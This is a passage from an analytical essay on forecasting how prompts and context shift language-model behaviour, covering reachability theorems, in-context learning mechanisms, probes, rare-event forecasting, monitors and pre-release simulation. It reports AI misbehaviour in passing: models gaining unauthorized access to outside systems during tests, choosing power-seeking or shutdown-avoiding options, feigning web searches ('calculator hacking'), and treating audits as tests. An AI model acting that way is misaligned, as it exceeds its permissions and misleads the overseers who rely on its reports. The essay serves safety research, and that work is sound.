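Here y is the layer's output at that position from the fixed text alone, and y⊥ is the part of y perpendicular to the desired vector. The user's tokens have to cancel y⊥, and γ limits how much each one can contribute. If y⊥ has length 3 and γ is 0.5, no prompt of five or fewer tokens can produce the desired output. At six tokens the threshold reaches 3, so the theorem no longer rules out that output.

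The formula for γ is

γ = σMe^s / g.

σ is the most the layer can stretch a vector that it copies, and M is the greatest length of a user token's vector. A user token can attract attention of at most e^s before normalization, and g is the fixed text's total attention on the same scale. This makes it possible to work out when the theorem can exclude anything at all. Suppose the fixed text has m tokens whose vectors are no longer than M. Then y is at most σM long and g is at most me^s, so kγ is at least σM × k/m. The condition can hold only if k is smaller than m. A many-shot prompt that is longer than the system prompt therefore makes the theorem vacuous, even for a single layer.

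Bhargava and colleagues also searched for prompts that would make whole models (Falcon 7B, Falcon 40B and Llama 7B) produce a chosen next token. They added these prompts to Wikipedia passages of 8 to 32 tokens. With at most ten added tokens, they could make a model produce the passage's true next token over 97% of the time, and any of the model's 75 most likely next tokens at least 85% of the time. For tokens drawn from the whole range of likelihood, the rate for Falcon 7B was 46%. Adding four or fewer tokens was enough to make some of the least likely tokens the most likely.

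A failed search doesn't prove that a token is unreachable, so these rates are lower bounds on what prompts can do. Among the tokens the search reached, the length of the prompt had little to do with how unlikely the token had been. An output's low probability in ordinary use is therefore poor evidence that a short prompt can't produce it. The experiments cover only single tokens, though, not behavior that lasts a whole conversation.

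### A guarantee from samples

One kind of guarantee is available for production models, and it doesn't require any knowledge of how they work. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, a toolkit from Apple, treat the model as a black box. A tester chooses a distribution of inputs, draws m of them at random and sorts the outputs into N categories. If m is at least N and at least

log(δ/N) / log(1 − p),

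then with probability at least 1 − δ, the sample contains every category that occurs with probability p or more. With two categories, harmful and harmless, 368 samples are enough to catch a 1% rate of harm with 95% confidence. For a rate of one in a million, the number is 3.7 million. If a reliable judge found no harm in that many answers, the developer would have a useful bound on the average rate.

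The guarantee applies only to the distribution that the tester chose, as Cheng and colleagues warn. In their experiments, they asked three models with 3 to 4 billion weights for stories with a specified degree of formality. Without examples, none of the models could cover the whole range within five turns. With five examples in the first request, two of them could. A tester who had sampled only prompts without examples would have wrongly concluded that those two models couldn't produce some degrees of formality.

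An attacker can use prompts that the tester's distribution rarely produces. Extending the guarantee to those prompts would require an argument about how the model works, and so far researchers have completed such arguments only for toy models.

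## Mechanistic predictions tested on new cases

Even without a guarantee, a developer can judge a mechanistic account by its record of forecasts. A forecast should count only if it could turn out wrong and researchers state it before they see the result, test it on cases they did not use for fitting, and compare it with a simple baseline. The forecast that more swapped labels will make NEG more likely is almost certain to come true, and anyone could make it without knowing about attention heads. A forecast that NEG will have a probability of 80% after 200 examples could easily be wrong, but it would still need a baseline, such as assuming that the probability stays the same as in the longest prompt already measured.

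Interpretability research often does not meet this standard. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of open problems, notes that the field has no agreed way to assess whether an account of a circuit is complete or generalizes, and that many findings rest on small sets of examples.

### Gradient descent inside the forward pass

Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a model's weights in small steps to lower the loss. According to one hypothesis, a transformer does something equivalent with the examples in its prompt. Its own weights stay fixed, but its layers improve a smaller model that exists only in the activations. If this were true, we could predict the effect of a set of examples by running gradient descent on them.

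von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, derived the equivalence for linear attention. The prompt contains N examples, each an input xᵢ with an output yᵢ, and then a new input x. The smaller model predicts Wx, and W starts at zero.

1. The loss is half the average squared error, (1/2N) Σ ‖Wxᵢ − yᵢ‖².
2. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes W from zero to (η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢᵀ.
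3. The prediction for the new input is then (η/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · x).
4. A linear attention head adds up values, each multiplied by the match between its key and the query. If the values are yᵢ, the keys are xᵢ, the query is x and the head scales its output by η/N, it computes the same sum.

One layer can therefore take one step. It also subtracts the current predictions from the examples' outputs, so the next layer receives the remaining errors.

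Suppose the examples are 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, the new input is 3, and η/N is 0.1. The first layer predicts 0.1 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 3. The remaining errors on the examples are 1 and 2, so the second layer adds 0.1 × (1 × 3 + 2 × 6) = 1.5, for a total of 4.5. Further layers bring the prediction closer to 6, the correct answer.

Von Oswald and colleagues trained one-layer models on random regression tasks to test whether training produces such a layer. On 10,000 new tasks, the models had the same loss as one gradient step with the best learning rate. Their weights also matched the derived weights after a simple rescaling.

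They then tested the models on inputs larger than those in training. A learning rate that suits small inputs overshoots on large ones. If all the numbers in the example double, the first step gives a slope of 4 instead of 2. Gradient descent therefore gets worse outside the training range, and the trained models got worse by the same amount. The hypothesis correctly predicted the size of the errors on unfamiliar inputs, although only for a toy model.

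The simple version of the hypothesis failed for models with more layers, because they did better than the same number of gradient steps. Von Oswald and colleagues added a correction that also transforms the inputs at each step, which meant tuning ten constants for five-layer models. The revised version matched the models, including on larger inputs, but they devised it after the simple version had failed. The match was weaker with ordinary attention, and the researchers expected their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

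### The same hypothesis in a pretrained language model

A transformer's ability to implement gradient descent doesn't show that training on ordinary text leads it to do so. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) make this distinction in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* and compare the weights derived to implement gradient descent with those of LLaMA 7B. In a model of that size, more than 99.99% of the entries in the derived key and query matrices would be zero, but the real matrices are far less sparse. The derived attention head also has to scale its output by η/N, the learning rate divided by the number of examples, and the derivation doesn't explain how a model would adjust to that number.

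If in-context learning works like a gradient step on a batch of examples, the order of the examples shouldn't matter, because the step adds up their contributions. Shen and colleagues put eight labeled news items into a prompt in ten orders, and fine-tuned copies of the model on the same items. The output probabilities varied much more across orders in the prompted model than in the fine-tuned ones, even when the fine-tuning used order-sensitive versions of gradient descent.

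They also compared the ten most likely next tokens from prompted and fine-tuned models on four classification tasks, with one to eight examples. A prompted model and a fine-tuned one agreed less than two prompted models given the same examples in different orders. Fine-tuning on eight news items gave 42% accuracy. It took 512 items to reach 69%, which is comparable to prompting with far fewer.

These results rule out the claim that examples in a prompt have the same effect on LLaMA 7B as fine-tuning the whole model on them. They leave open whether the model runs gradient descent on some smaller internal model. Shen and colleagues tried updating only part of one middle or late layer, which didn't reproduce the effect of the prompt examples either, but they couldn't test every subset of weights. The internal-model hypothesis is hard to refute unless its supporters specify the internal model,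 its loss and its learning rate. Without those details, it also can't predict what a language model will do, such as the probability it will give NEG after 200 examples.

Later work hasn't settled the question. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) says it is still unclear whether results from simplified settings transfer to standard transformers. Dherin and colleagues rewrite any context as a series of weight changes, but they could show that these changes equal an ordinary gradient step only for linear attention with hand-chosen weights. *High-Dimensional Statistics* describes the idea that each layer takes one gradient step as "still-debated".

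*The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites an experiment by Hill and colleagues in which transformers trained on regression failed when the prompts came from a different distribution. They interpret this as evidence of memorization. The failure is evidence that the models had not learned exact least squares, but it is weaker evidence against gradient descent, because a few steps with a fixed learning rate also fail on unfamiliar inputs.

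### Checking whether a known mechanism is still at work

A more practical use of mechanisms is to predict which of a model's answers are wrong. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, do this for prompts that differ from those on which they located the mechanism. One of their tasks asks for the name that isn't repeated. After "Ada and Tom were working at the school. Tom decided to give a book to", the right answer is "Ada". Their main method, counterfactual simulation, works as follows:

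1. Start with an algorithm that earlier research found in models. Here, the model works out whether the unrepeated name came first or second, then outputs the name in that position.
2. Using prompts that the model answers correctly, find the directions in its activations that carry the position. Swapping only these directions between two prompts should change the answer as the algorithm implies.
3. For a new prompt, copy the contents of those directions into several prompts that the model answers correctly. If the new prompt's position is "first", a prompt about Eve and Sam should now lead to "Eve".
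4. The more reliably this works, the more likely the answer to the new prompt is to be correct.

Huang and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B Instruct on five tasks. Besides the names task, the model had to judge whether a price lies in a range, give a city's country, answer multiple-choice questions, and follow an instruction to hide its knowledge of Harry Potter. They then changed the prompts in ways that shouldn't affect the right answer, choosing changes that lowered the model's accuracy.

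One baseline was the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer. Another was an ordinary probe at the last token of the prompt, trained to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The table shows one change per task. The numbers are AUROC scores, where random guessing gives 0.5. The confidence column shows the best of four versions of that baseline.

| Task | Change to the prompt | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation |
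|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Prices | Different currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Cities | Examples only from Suriname | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Multiple choice | Extra option stating that A is correct | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter | Reworded prompt | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes that Huang and colleagues tested, and its average AUROC was about 14% higher than earlier methods'. Its advantage was largest on the tasks involving names and prices, where researchers know the algorithm well. On the Harry Potter task, its advantage over confidence scores was smaller than the measurement uncertainty.

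The cities task is the closest to in-context learning, because the prompt contains two solved examples. When both examples were cities in Vietnam, the model was right 89% of the time, and confidence and simulation predicted its errors equally well (0.933 and 0.932). When both were cities in Suriname, accuracy fell to 72%. Confidence then predicted errors much less well, but simulation predicted them as well as before. The model's probabilities only partly reflected the drop in accuracy that the Suriname examples caused.

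This success seems to depend on knowing the mechanism, not just on having access to the activations. Features in many parts of the network predicted correctness on the original prompts, but only a few, all of which affected the answers, still did so on changed prompts. Some features in early layers also had strong effects on the answers but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them correctly even when its final answer is wrong.

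The method has to run the model on the new prompt and on every comparison prompt. It can flag an answer as probably wrong when nobody knows the right one, but it can't forecast behavior in a new context without first running the model on it. It also needs a person to supply the algorithm, and no one has a comparable algorithm for how a model adopts a hostile persona.

### When a model holds the right answer but gives another

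In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) study a simpler kind of error. Their prompts assign tasks to eight people or things, in lines such as "baker: sweep". After 64 random tokens, the model must name the baker's task. Every trial uses new random pairs, so the model can't rely on facts from training.

They trained a probe to identify the right task from the activations at the end of the prompt. They used separate trials to train the probe, choose the layer and measure the results. On trials the models got wrong, the probe still identified the right task about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight tasks in the prompt. The models had therefore sometimes encoded the right task without using it.

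The score for each trial is the probe's confidence, made negative if the probe disagrees with the model's answer, so that disagreement counts as a sign of error. A probe that is 90% confident gives a score of 0.9 if it agrees and −0.9 if it disagrees. Across 16 models with 410 million to 14 billion weights, this score predicted errors better than the model's own confidence did, by an average of 0.079 AUROC. Without the sign, the probe's confidence was no better than the model's, because a probe can be confident and correct when the model is wrong.

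Ravulapalli and colleagues also applied the probe to new kinds of prompts without retraining it. They changed the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of distraction, and tested six models. The probe did better than the model's confidence in all 18 combinations of model and change, by an average of 0.100, compared with 0.120 for the same models on the original prompts. When two changes occurred together, the probe did worse than confidence for one model, OLMoE, by 0.08 to 0.15.

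Confidence may be too weak a baseline. The researchers also tried entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible answers. On the original prompts, the probe's advantage over entropy was only 0.025, with an interval from −0.025 to 0.078. They didn't compare the probe with entropy on changed prompts, so we don't know how much of the 0.100 advantage would remain.

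Pushing the activations toward the probe's answer raised accuracy in all eight models tested this way, by an average of 17 percentage points, so the probe reads something that can affect the output. But when a later instruction replaced an earlier assignment, the probe did little better than guessing on the trials the model got wrong. This is a serious weakness for monitoring conversations, where people often correct or replace what they said before.

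### The main predictions side by side

The table lists the main predictions about in-context learning and how they turned out.

| Study | What it predicted | Basis | Models | Comparison | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | A changed attention layer lets one-layer models gain from context | Induction circuit | Small transformers | Unmodified models | Correct |
| Dong and colleagues | Task vectors fail on two-way tasks | Theory of a simplified transformer | Llama 7B | Real examples | 55% against 100% on letter case, less clear elsewhere |
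| Wurgaft and colleagues | Time until a model memorizes grows faster than the number of tasks | Loss and complexity, three fitted constants | Small transformers | Measured times | Correct, but the longest times exceeded the forecast |
| Gibson and colleagues | Slowing the induction circuit lets models memorize more chains | Race between circuits | Two-layer transformers | Normal training | Correct, threshold roughly doubled |
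| Piotrowski and colleagues | One attention head is too few for some data | Belief updates | One-layer transformers | Two heads | Correct |
| Letey and colleagues | Which test tasks cause the most error | Theory of linear attention | Two-layer transformer | Simpler similarity measure | Correlation of 0.99 against 0.96 |
| Arora and colleagues | The rest of a shot-count curve from its first 5% | Bayesian law | Small transformers | Power law | Error of 0.049 against 0.062 |
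| Montgomery and colleagues | Accuracy on prompts over 10,000 tokens | Fitted curve | Llama 2 | Measured scores | Errors of 0.006 to 0.067 |
| Bigelow and colleagues | Persona answers at held-out steering strengths | Formula with four fitted constants | Llama, Qwen, Gemma | Measured probabilities | Correlations of 0.97 to 0.98 |
| Lu and colleagues | Rate of harmful next answers | Assistant Axis | Llama, Qwen, Gemma | Average rate | Typical error 8–15% lower |
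| von Oswald and colleagues | Loss on larger inputs | Gradient descent | One-layer linear attention | Measured loss | Correct |
| Shen and colleagues | Prompting has the same effect as fine-tuning (the claim they tested) | Gradient descent | LLaMA 7B | Examples in another order | Wrong |
| Huang and colleagues | Which answers are right on changed prompts | Known algorithms | Llama 3 8B | Confidence, ordinary probes | Best on 8 of 10 changes |
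| Ravulapalli and colleagues | Which answers are wrong on changed prompts | Frozen probe | Six open models | Confidence | AUROC 0.10 higher |

The successful predictions based on circuits mostly concern which models can learn something and what happens when researchers alter them. The forecasts for longer prompts come from fitted curves or theories of inference. Several rows compare a prediction only with measurements or an altered model, so they show whether the prediction was right but not whether a simple guess would have done as well. A theory can also make a correct prediction and still be partly wrong. For example, induction heads turned out to matter much less for few-shot accuracy in larger models than Olsson and colleagues had proposed.

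### A direct comparison with a fitted curve

None of the studies in the table scores a mechanistic prediction and a fitted curve on the same held-out contexts. An experiment with the swapped film labels could make this comparison. Two forecasters would receive a model's answers to prompts with up to 16 examples. One would fit a curve to the answers, and the other could also examine the model's activations. Both would then forecast the probability of NEG at 64 and 256 examples.

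A simple mechanistic forecast could start from the examples' share of a head's attention. For n examples this is n/(n + k), if the rest of the prompt draws as much attention as k examples. Suppose the log-odds of NEG rise in proportion to that share:

log-odds = b + s × n/(n + k).

The experimenter would measure b in a prompt without examples and k from the attention weights of the function-vector heads. The experimenter could estimate the constant s, which is the effect when those heads attend only to the examples, by inserting a function vector into a prompt without examples.

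Suppose these measurements give b = −4, s = 3 and k = 5. A fitted curve of the kind used for personas, −4 + 0.62 × n^0.49, gives almost the same results for short prompts.

| Examples | Fitted curve | Mechanistic forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 4 | 6% | 6% |
| 16 | 17% | 15% |
| 64 | 68% | 23% |
| 256 | over 99% | 26% |

The fitted curve puts the transition at about 45 examples. Under the mechanistic forecast, NEG never exceeds 27%, so a single set of long prompts could show which forecast is better. The mechanistic forecast could easily fail, because several heads with different values of k might contribute, or later layers might not convert attention into log-odds linearly.

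To make the comparison fair, the experimenters should publish both forecasts before running the long prompts. They should use many sets of examples, several models that played no part in developing the methods, and some prompts that present the reviews as quotations. A third forecast should assume that nothing changes after 16 examples. The mechanistic forecaster also sees the answers to the short prompts, so the experimenters should judge the benefit of examining the heads by how much lower its error is than the fitted curve's.

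## What a predictive theory would have to deliver for safety

Even if the mechanistic forecast did better in that comparison, and swapped labels never raised the probability of NEG above 27%, a developer would still have to use such forecasts to make product decisions. Four of these decisions depend on how a context changes behavior.

| Decision | Forecast it needs | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
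| How long a context to allow | The length at which a behavior exceeds a tolerated rate | Harm, or a needlessly restricted product |
| Which contexts to test before release | A ranking of untested contexts by risk | Tests wasted on safe contexts |
| When a monitor should interrupt | The probability that the next answer will do harm | Missed harm, or interrupted harmless conversations |
| Whether old results apply to a new model | How much the new model's behavior will differ | Surprises after release, or needless retesting |

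A theory that supported all four would have to meet seven requirements:

- Developers can measure its inputs before deployment.
- Each forecast has a calibrated error range, so ranges labeled 90% contain the true result about nine times in ten.
- It is accurate for rare behavior as well as for averages.
- It covers documents, tool outputs and dialogue as well as repeated examples.
- It still holds when someone chooses the context to cause harm.
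- It transfers to new models, or specifies what to measure again.
- It gives advance notice when its own assumptions are about to fail.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) names prediction in untested settings as a goal of the field, and calls it "arguably impossible" without understanding a model's internals. It also describes the ambition of showing that a model contains no mechanism that would make it deliberately misbehave. This would cover untested contexts, but it requires a complete account of the model. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an analysis may identify one pathway behind a behavior and miss others. The survey regards this as an open challenge rather than a fundamental barrier.

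### How uncertainty shortens the safe context

Suppose a developer tolerates a harmful behavior in at most one answer in 10,000, which corresponds to log-odds of −9.21. Suppose also that a theory predicts log-odds of −12 with no examples and an increase of 0.05 per example. Its central forecast then reaches the developer's limit at about 56 examples.

A cautious developer would use the upper end of the error range instead. The upper end reaches the limit at about 36 examples if the range is ±1 in log-odds, and at about 16 if it is ±2. Narrowing the range from ±2 to ±1 therefore more than doubles the number of examples the developer can allow, even though the central forecast stays the same.

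This works only if the ranges are calibrated, and checking that takes many forecasts. If 20 independent forecasts have correct 90% ranges, about two should miss, and five or more would miss only about 4% of the time. Most of the studies of shot counts report a correlation or an average error. A developer can't work out from either one how wide a range to put around a forecast for an untested length.

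### Ten cases in ten million conversations

A behavior with a probability of one in a million appears about ten times in ten million conversations. A curve with an average error of three percentage points can't reveal it, because three percent of ten million is 300,000. If a longer context made the behavior a hundred times as common, it would appear about 1,000 times, but the curve would rise by only a hundredth of a percentage point. Ordinary tests would probably miss the behavior at the original rate too, because a sample of 10,000 conversations has only about a 1% chance of containing a case.

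Jones and colleagues get more information from a small sample by measuring each query's elicitation probability p, the share of answers to that query that show the behavior. A query can have a p of one in a thousand and still look safe in a single trial. Their forecast has four steps:

1. Measure p for each query in the test set.
2. Convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of queries scoring at least that high.
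4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected after release. This gives a forecast of p for the riskiest of the n queries.

Extreme value theory, the mathematics of maximums, gives a reason to expect a straight line. If the line holds, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by the same factor. In this invented example, the first two rows are measurements and the factor is two thirds.

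| Queries | −log p for the riskiest query | p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 6.5% |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests to Claude models for information about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all the sample sizes they tried, forecasts were that close in 72% of cases. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

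In another experiment, they generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants with various jobs and personalities, and measured how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose options such as seeking power or avoiding a shutdown in multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability had an average error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. On questions where no prompt in the small sample had made the bad option more likely than not, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18. The advantage was therefore smaller on the questions for which a developer most needs a forecast.

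A factor of ten is a wide margin, since it could mean ten cases or a hundred. The misuse tests also mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out every other wording. Jones and colleagues give no error ranges, and they assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones. If the sample contains no conversations of a thousand turns, its ten highest scores may contain no information about such conversations. Mechanistic knowledge could help by identifying kinds of context that are missing from the sample.

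### When someone chooses the context to cause harm

Suppose one prompt in 100,000 makes a model misbehave half the time, and the rest never cause misbehavior. If users' prompts were a random sample, we would forecast about 50 cases of misbehavior in ten million conversations. But if an attacker publishes one of the bad prompts and 1% of conversations use it, there would be about 50,000 cases, a thousand times the forecast, even though the model hasn't changed.

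Worst-case theorems can show that such prompts exist under certain conditions, but a developer also needs to know how much effort it takes to find one. A useful forecast would give an attacker's chance of success for a given number of attempts and kind of access. Jones and colleagues' method does this for attackers who draw their prompts from a fixed source, but not for those who use each refusal to adjust the next prompt.

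An attacker can also choose where to put the text. A theory based only on the number of examples would predict the same effect from harmful advice in documents as from the same advice in earlier assistant answers, but Liu and colleagues found very different effects. To cover documents and tool outputs, a theory has to predict which parts of a context a given model will treat as evidence about how to behave.

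### Ten thousand flags for ninety cases

If harmful conversations are rare enough, most of a monitor's flags will be false alarms, even if it catches 90% of harmful conversations and flags only 0.1% of harmless ones. For example, if 100 out of ten million conversations are harmful, the monitor catches 90 of them but also flags about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged conversations are harmful.

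Whether this is good enough depends on what a flag triggers. Interrupting a conversation is worthwhile if the severity of the possible harm, multiplied by its probability, exceeds the harm done by interrupting. With these numbers, the possible harm would have to be at least 112 times as bad as an interruption. Help with a biological weapon may be that bad, but a rude answer probably isn't.

A second check can reduce false alarms. If it keeps 90% of the real cases and clears 99% of the false alarms, 81 real cases remain among about 181 flags. The two checks together miss 19 real cases, compared with 10 for the first check alone. This assumes that the second check's accuracy doesn't drop on conversations the first one misclassified, which is optimistic.

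Published results for monitors often omit the numbers this calculation needs. The correlation between Assistant Axis readings and harm, for example, gives neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate. Reported false-alarm rates can be much higher than 0.1%. Kramár and colleagues' probe with ten-token windows flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts, which would mean about 120,000 false alarms in ten million conversations.

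Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for rare events. During some cybersecurity tests, Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems because a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. The search found four incidents, all already known, and no others of similar or greater severity.

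That is one incident for every 2.3 million flags. Such a broad first filter was practical because a model reviewed the flags and nobody had to stop a live conversation. An earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts had found only three of the incidents, because it left out a set of transcripts where internet access also turned out to be available. A monitor's detection rate doesn't measure this kind of error, since it is calculated only from the conversations the monitor checks.

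### What developers measured in 2026

Developers now test some of the contexts a predictive theory would have to cover. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on difficult requests from real use and on severe scenarios in which the danger comes from the broader context rather than an explicit request. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports gains on tests in which earlier turns, either in the same long conversation or in previous conversations, change the meaning of a later request. These tests measure behavior only in selected contexts, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

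A new model can also be safer overall but more susceptible to particular contexts. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures of alignment but was slightly more susceptible to harmful system prompts and to prefills, which are opening words that someone else writes for the model's answer.

Developers also use evidence from inside their models. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of Anthropic's automated behavioral audit. A judge then scored whether the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts scored at least 6 out of 10, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of this awareness's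 effect on behavior. The internal evidence therefore suggests that the audit may not represent ordinary use, but it doesn't provide a corrected forecast of how the model will behave there.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses several kinds of evidence to argue that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models is low. It considers misalignment that appears only in certain contexts separately, and concludes that the expected harm from unknown severe forms of it is low. One limitation it lists is that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects.

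In October, researchers at METR, which evaluates AI models, examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were strong enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly lightweight and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

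Limited capability is a reason that will stop applying as models improve. The doubt about detection is more fundamental, because a reassuring result is weak evidence if a dangerous model would probably have produced it too. Suppose an assessment finds low risk 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is high. A finding of low risk then multiplies the odds that the risk is low by only 95/80, or about 1.2. If the assessment found low risk only 10% of the time when the risk was high, the same finding would multiply those odds by 9.5.

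A theory of context could strengthen such an assessment by predicting which contexts would make a model misbehave. If developers planted a weakness in a model and the theory helped them find it, they would have some evidence that it could also help them find unknown weaknesses.

### Forecasts from replayed conversations

Developers could also put the effort into broad behavioral tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe one such test at OpenAI. They take real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next answer. Another model checks the answers for 20 kinds of misbehavior, and the researchers use the rate of each kind to forecast how often it will occur after release.

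The simulated contexts are realistic by construction. A detector classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each traditional evaluation. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases where a rate changed at least 1.5-fold after release. An evaluation built from prompts that had caused trouble before was right in seven.

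A much simpler forecast, that each rate would stay the same as in the previous model, was harder to beat. When Williams and colleagues compared the two for GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, but its average score was no better. Where rates changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation did better in eight of 11 cases. Any theory that claims to transfer across models should also be tested against this baseline.

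The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between the simulation and the real product, and estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold without them. Developers could look for this source of error before a release by having the old model answer its own past conversations again in the simulation and comparing the results with its known rates.

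The simulation meets some of the seven requirements better than any mechanistic method does. The developer has its inputs before release, and it covers ordinary dialogue. Outsiders can use public conversations instead, but the average error then rises from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold. The ChatGPT study excluded conversations with attached files, so it doesn't cover documents that users upload. For coding tasks, Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the responses of software tools. When this model had the original code, past tool responses and other aids, a judge picked the imitation as real 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.

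Deployment simulation is weakest on rare events and deliberate attacks. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Earlier conversations can't represent attacks or uses that nobody has tried. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents the method as a complement to targeted tests and red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker. OpenAI has since used it for GPT-6 Astra. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, Astra produced about half as many flags for severe misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

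The simulation replays situations that have already occurred, so it doesn't refute the claim that predicting behavior in new situations requires understanding the model's internals. Replaying conversations estimates how often a model will misbehave in familiar use, while a mechanistic theory would be most valuable for contexts with no precedent.

### What an incomplete theory could still do

A theory could improve testing without meeting all seven requirements. Choosing which contexts to test requires only a ranking, not exact probabilities or error ranges. Suppose 100 of 100,000 candidate contexts cause a harmful shift, and the developer can test only 1,000. Testing 1,000 at random would find one harmful context on average. If a score computed from the model's activations placed 20 of the harmful contexts in its top 1,000, testing that 1,000 would find all 20. The score would be very useful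 for finding failures before release, even though it couldn't be used to set a length limit.

The developer couldn't use the 2% failure rate in those tests as an estimate for ordinary use, because it had used the score to select risky contexts. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations in future simulations and then correcting for it. If a simulation includes a kind of conversation 50 times as often as real use does, each failure in those conversations counts as one-fiftieth of a failure. The correction works only if the sample includes some of every kind of context, including those the theory predicts are safe.

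A signal can help with ranking even if it doesn't cause the behavior. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) points out that interpretability researchers often test whether they can predict the effect of an intervention, but rarely whether they can predict a model's answers to unfamiliar inputs. It proposes predicting those answers from the model's internals on familiar data. In one of its experiments, ablations left the behavior on unfamiliar inputs unchanged, so internal patterns can be informative without being the cause. Such patterns may be enough for choosing tests, but relying on them for a safety limit is riskier, because a pattern that only accompanies a behavior can disappear while the behavior remains.

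The value of the mechanistic work depends on how well other methods would find bad contexts. In the example, finding 20 bad contexts by random testing would take about 20,000 tests, so the activation score is worthwhile if it takes less work than the 19,000 tests it saves. But if a simple classifier that reads only the text placed 15 of the bad contexts in its top 1,000, the activation score would find only five more. Developers can run this comparison now on contexts they have already tested, by hiding the results from both methods and checking which ranking finds more of the known failures.
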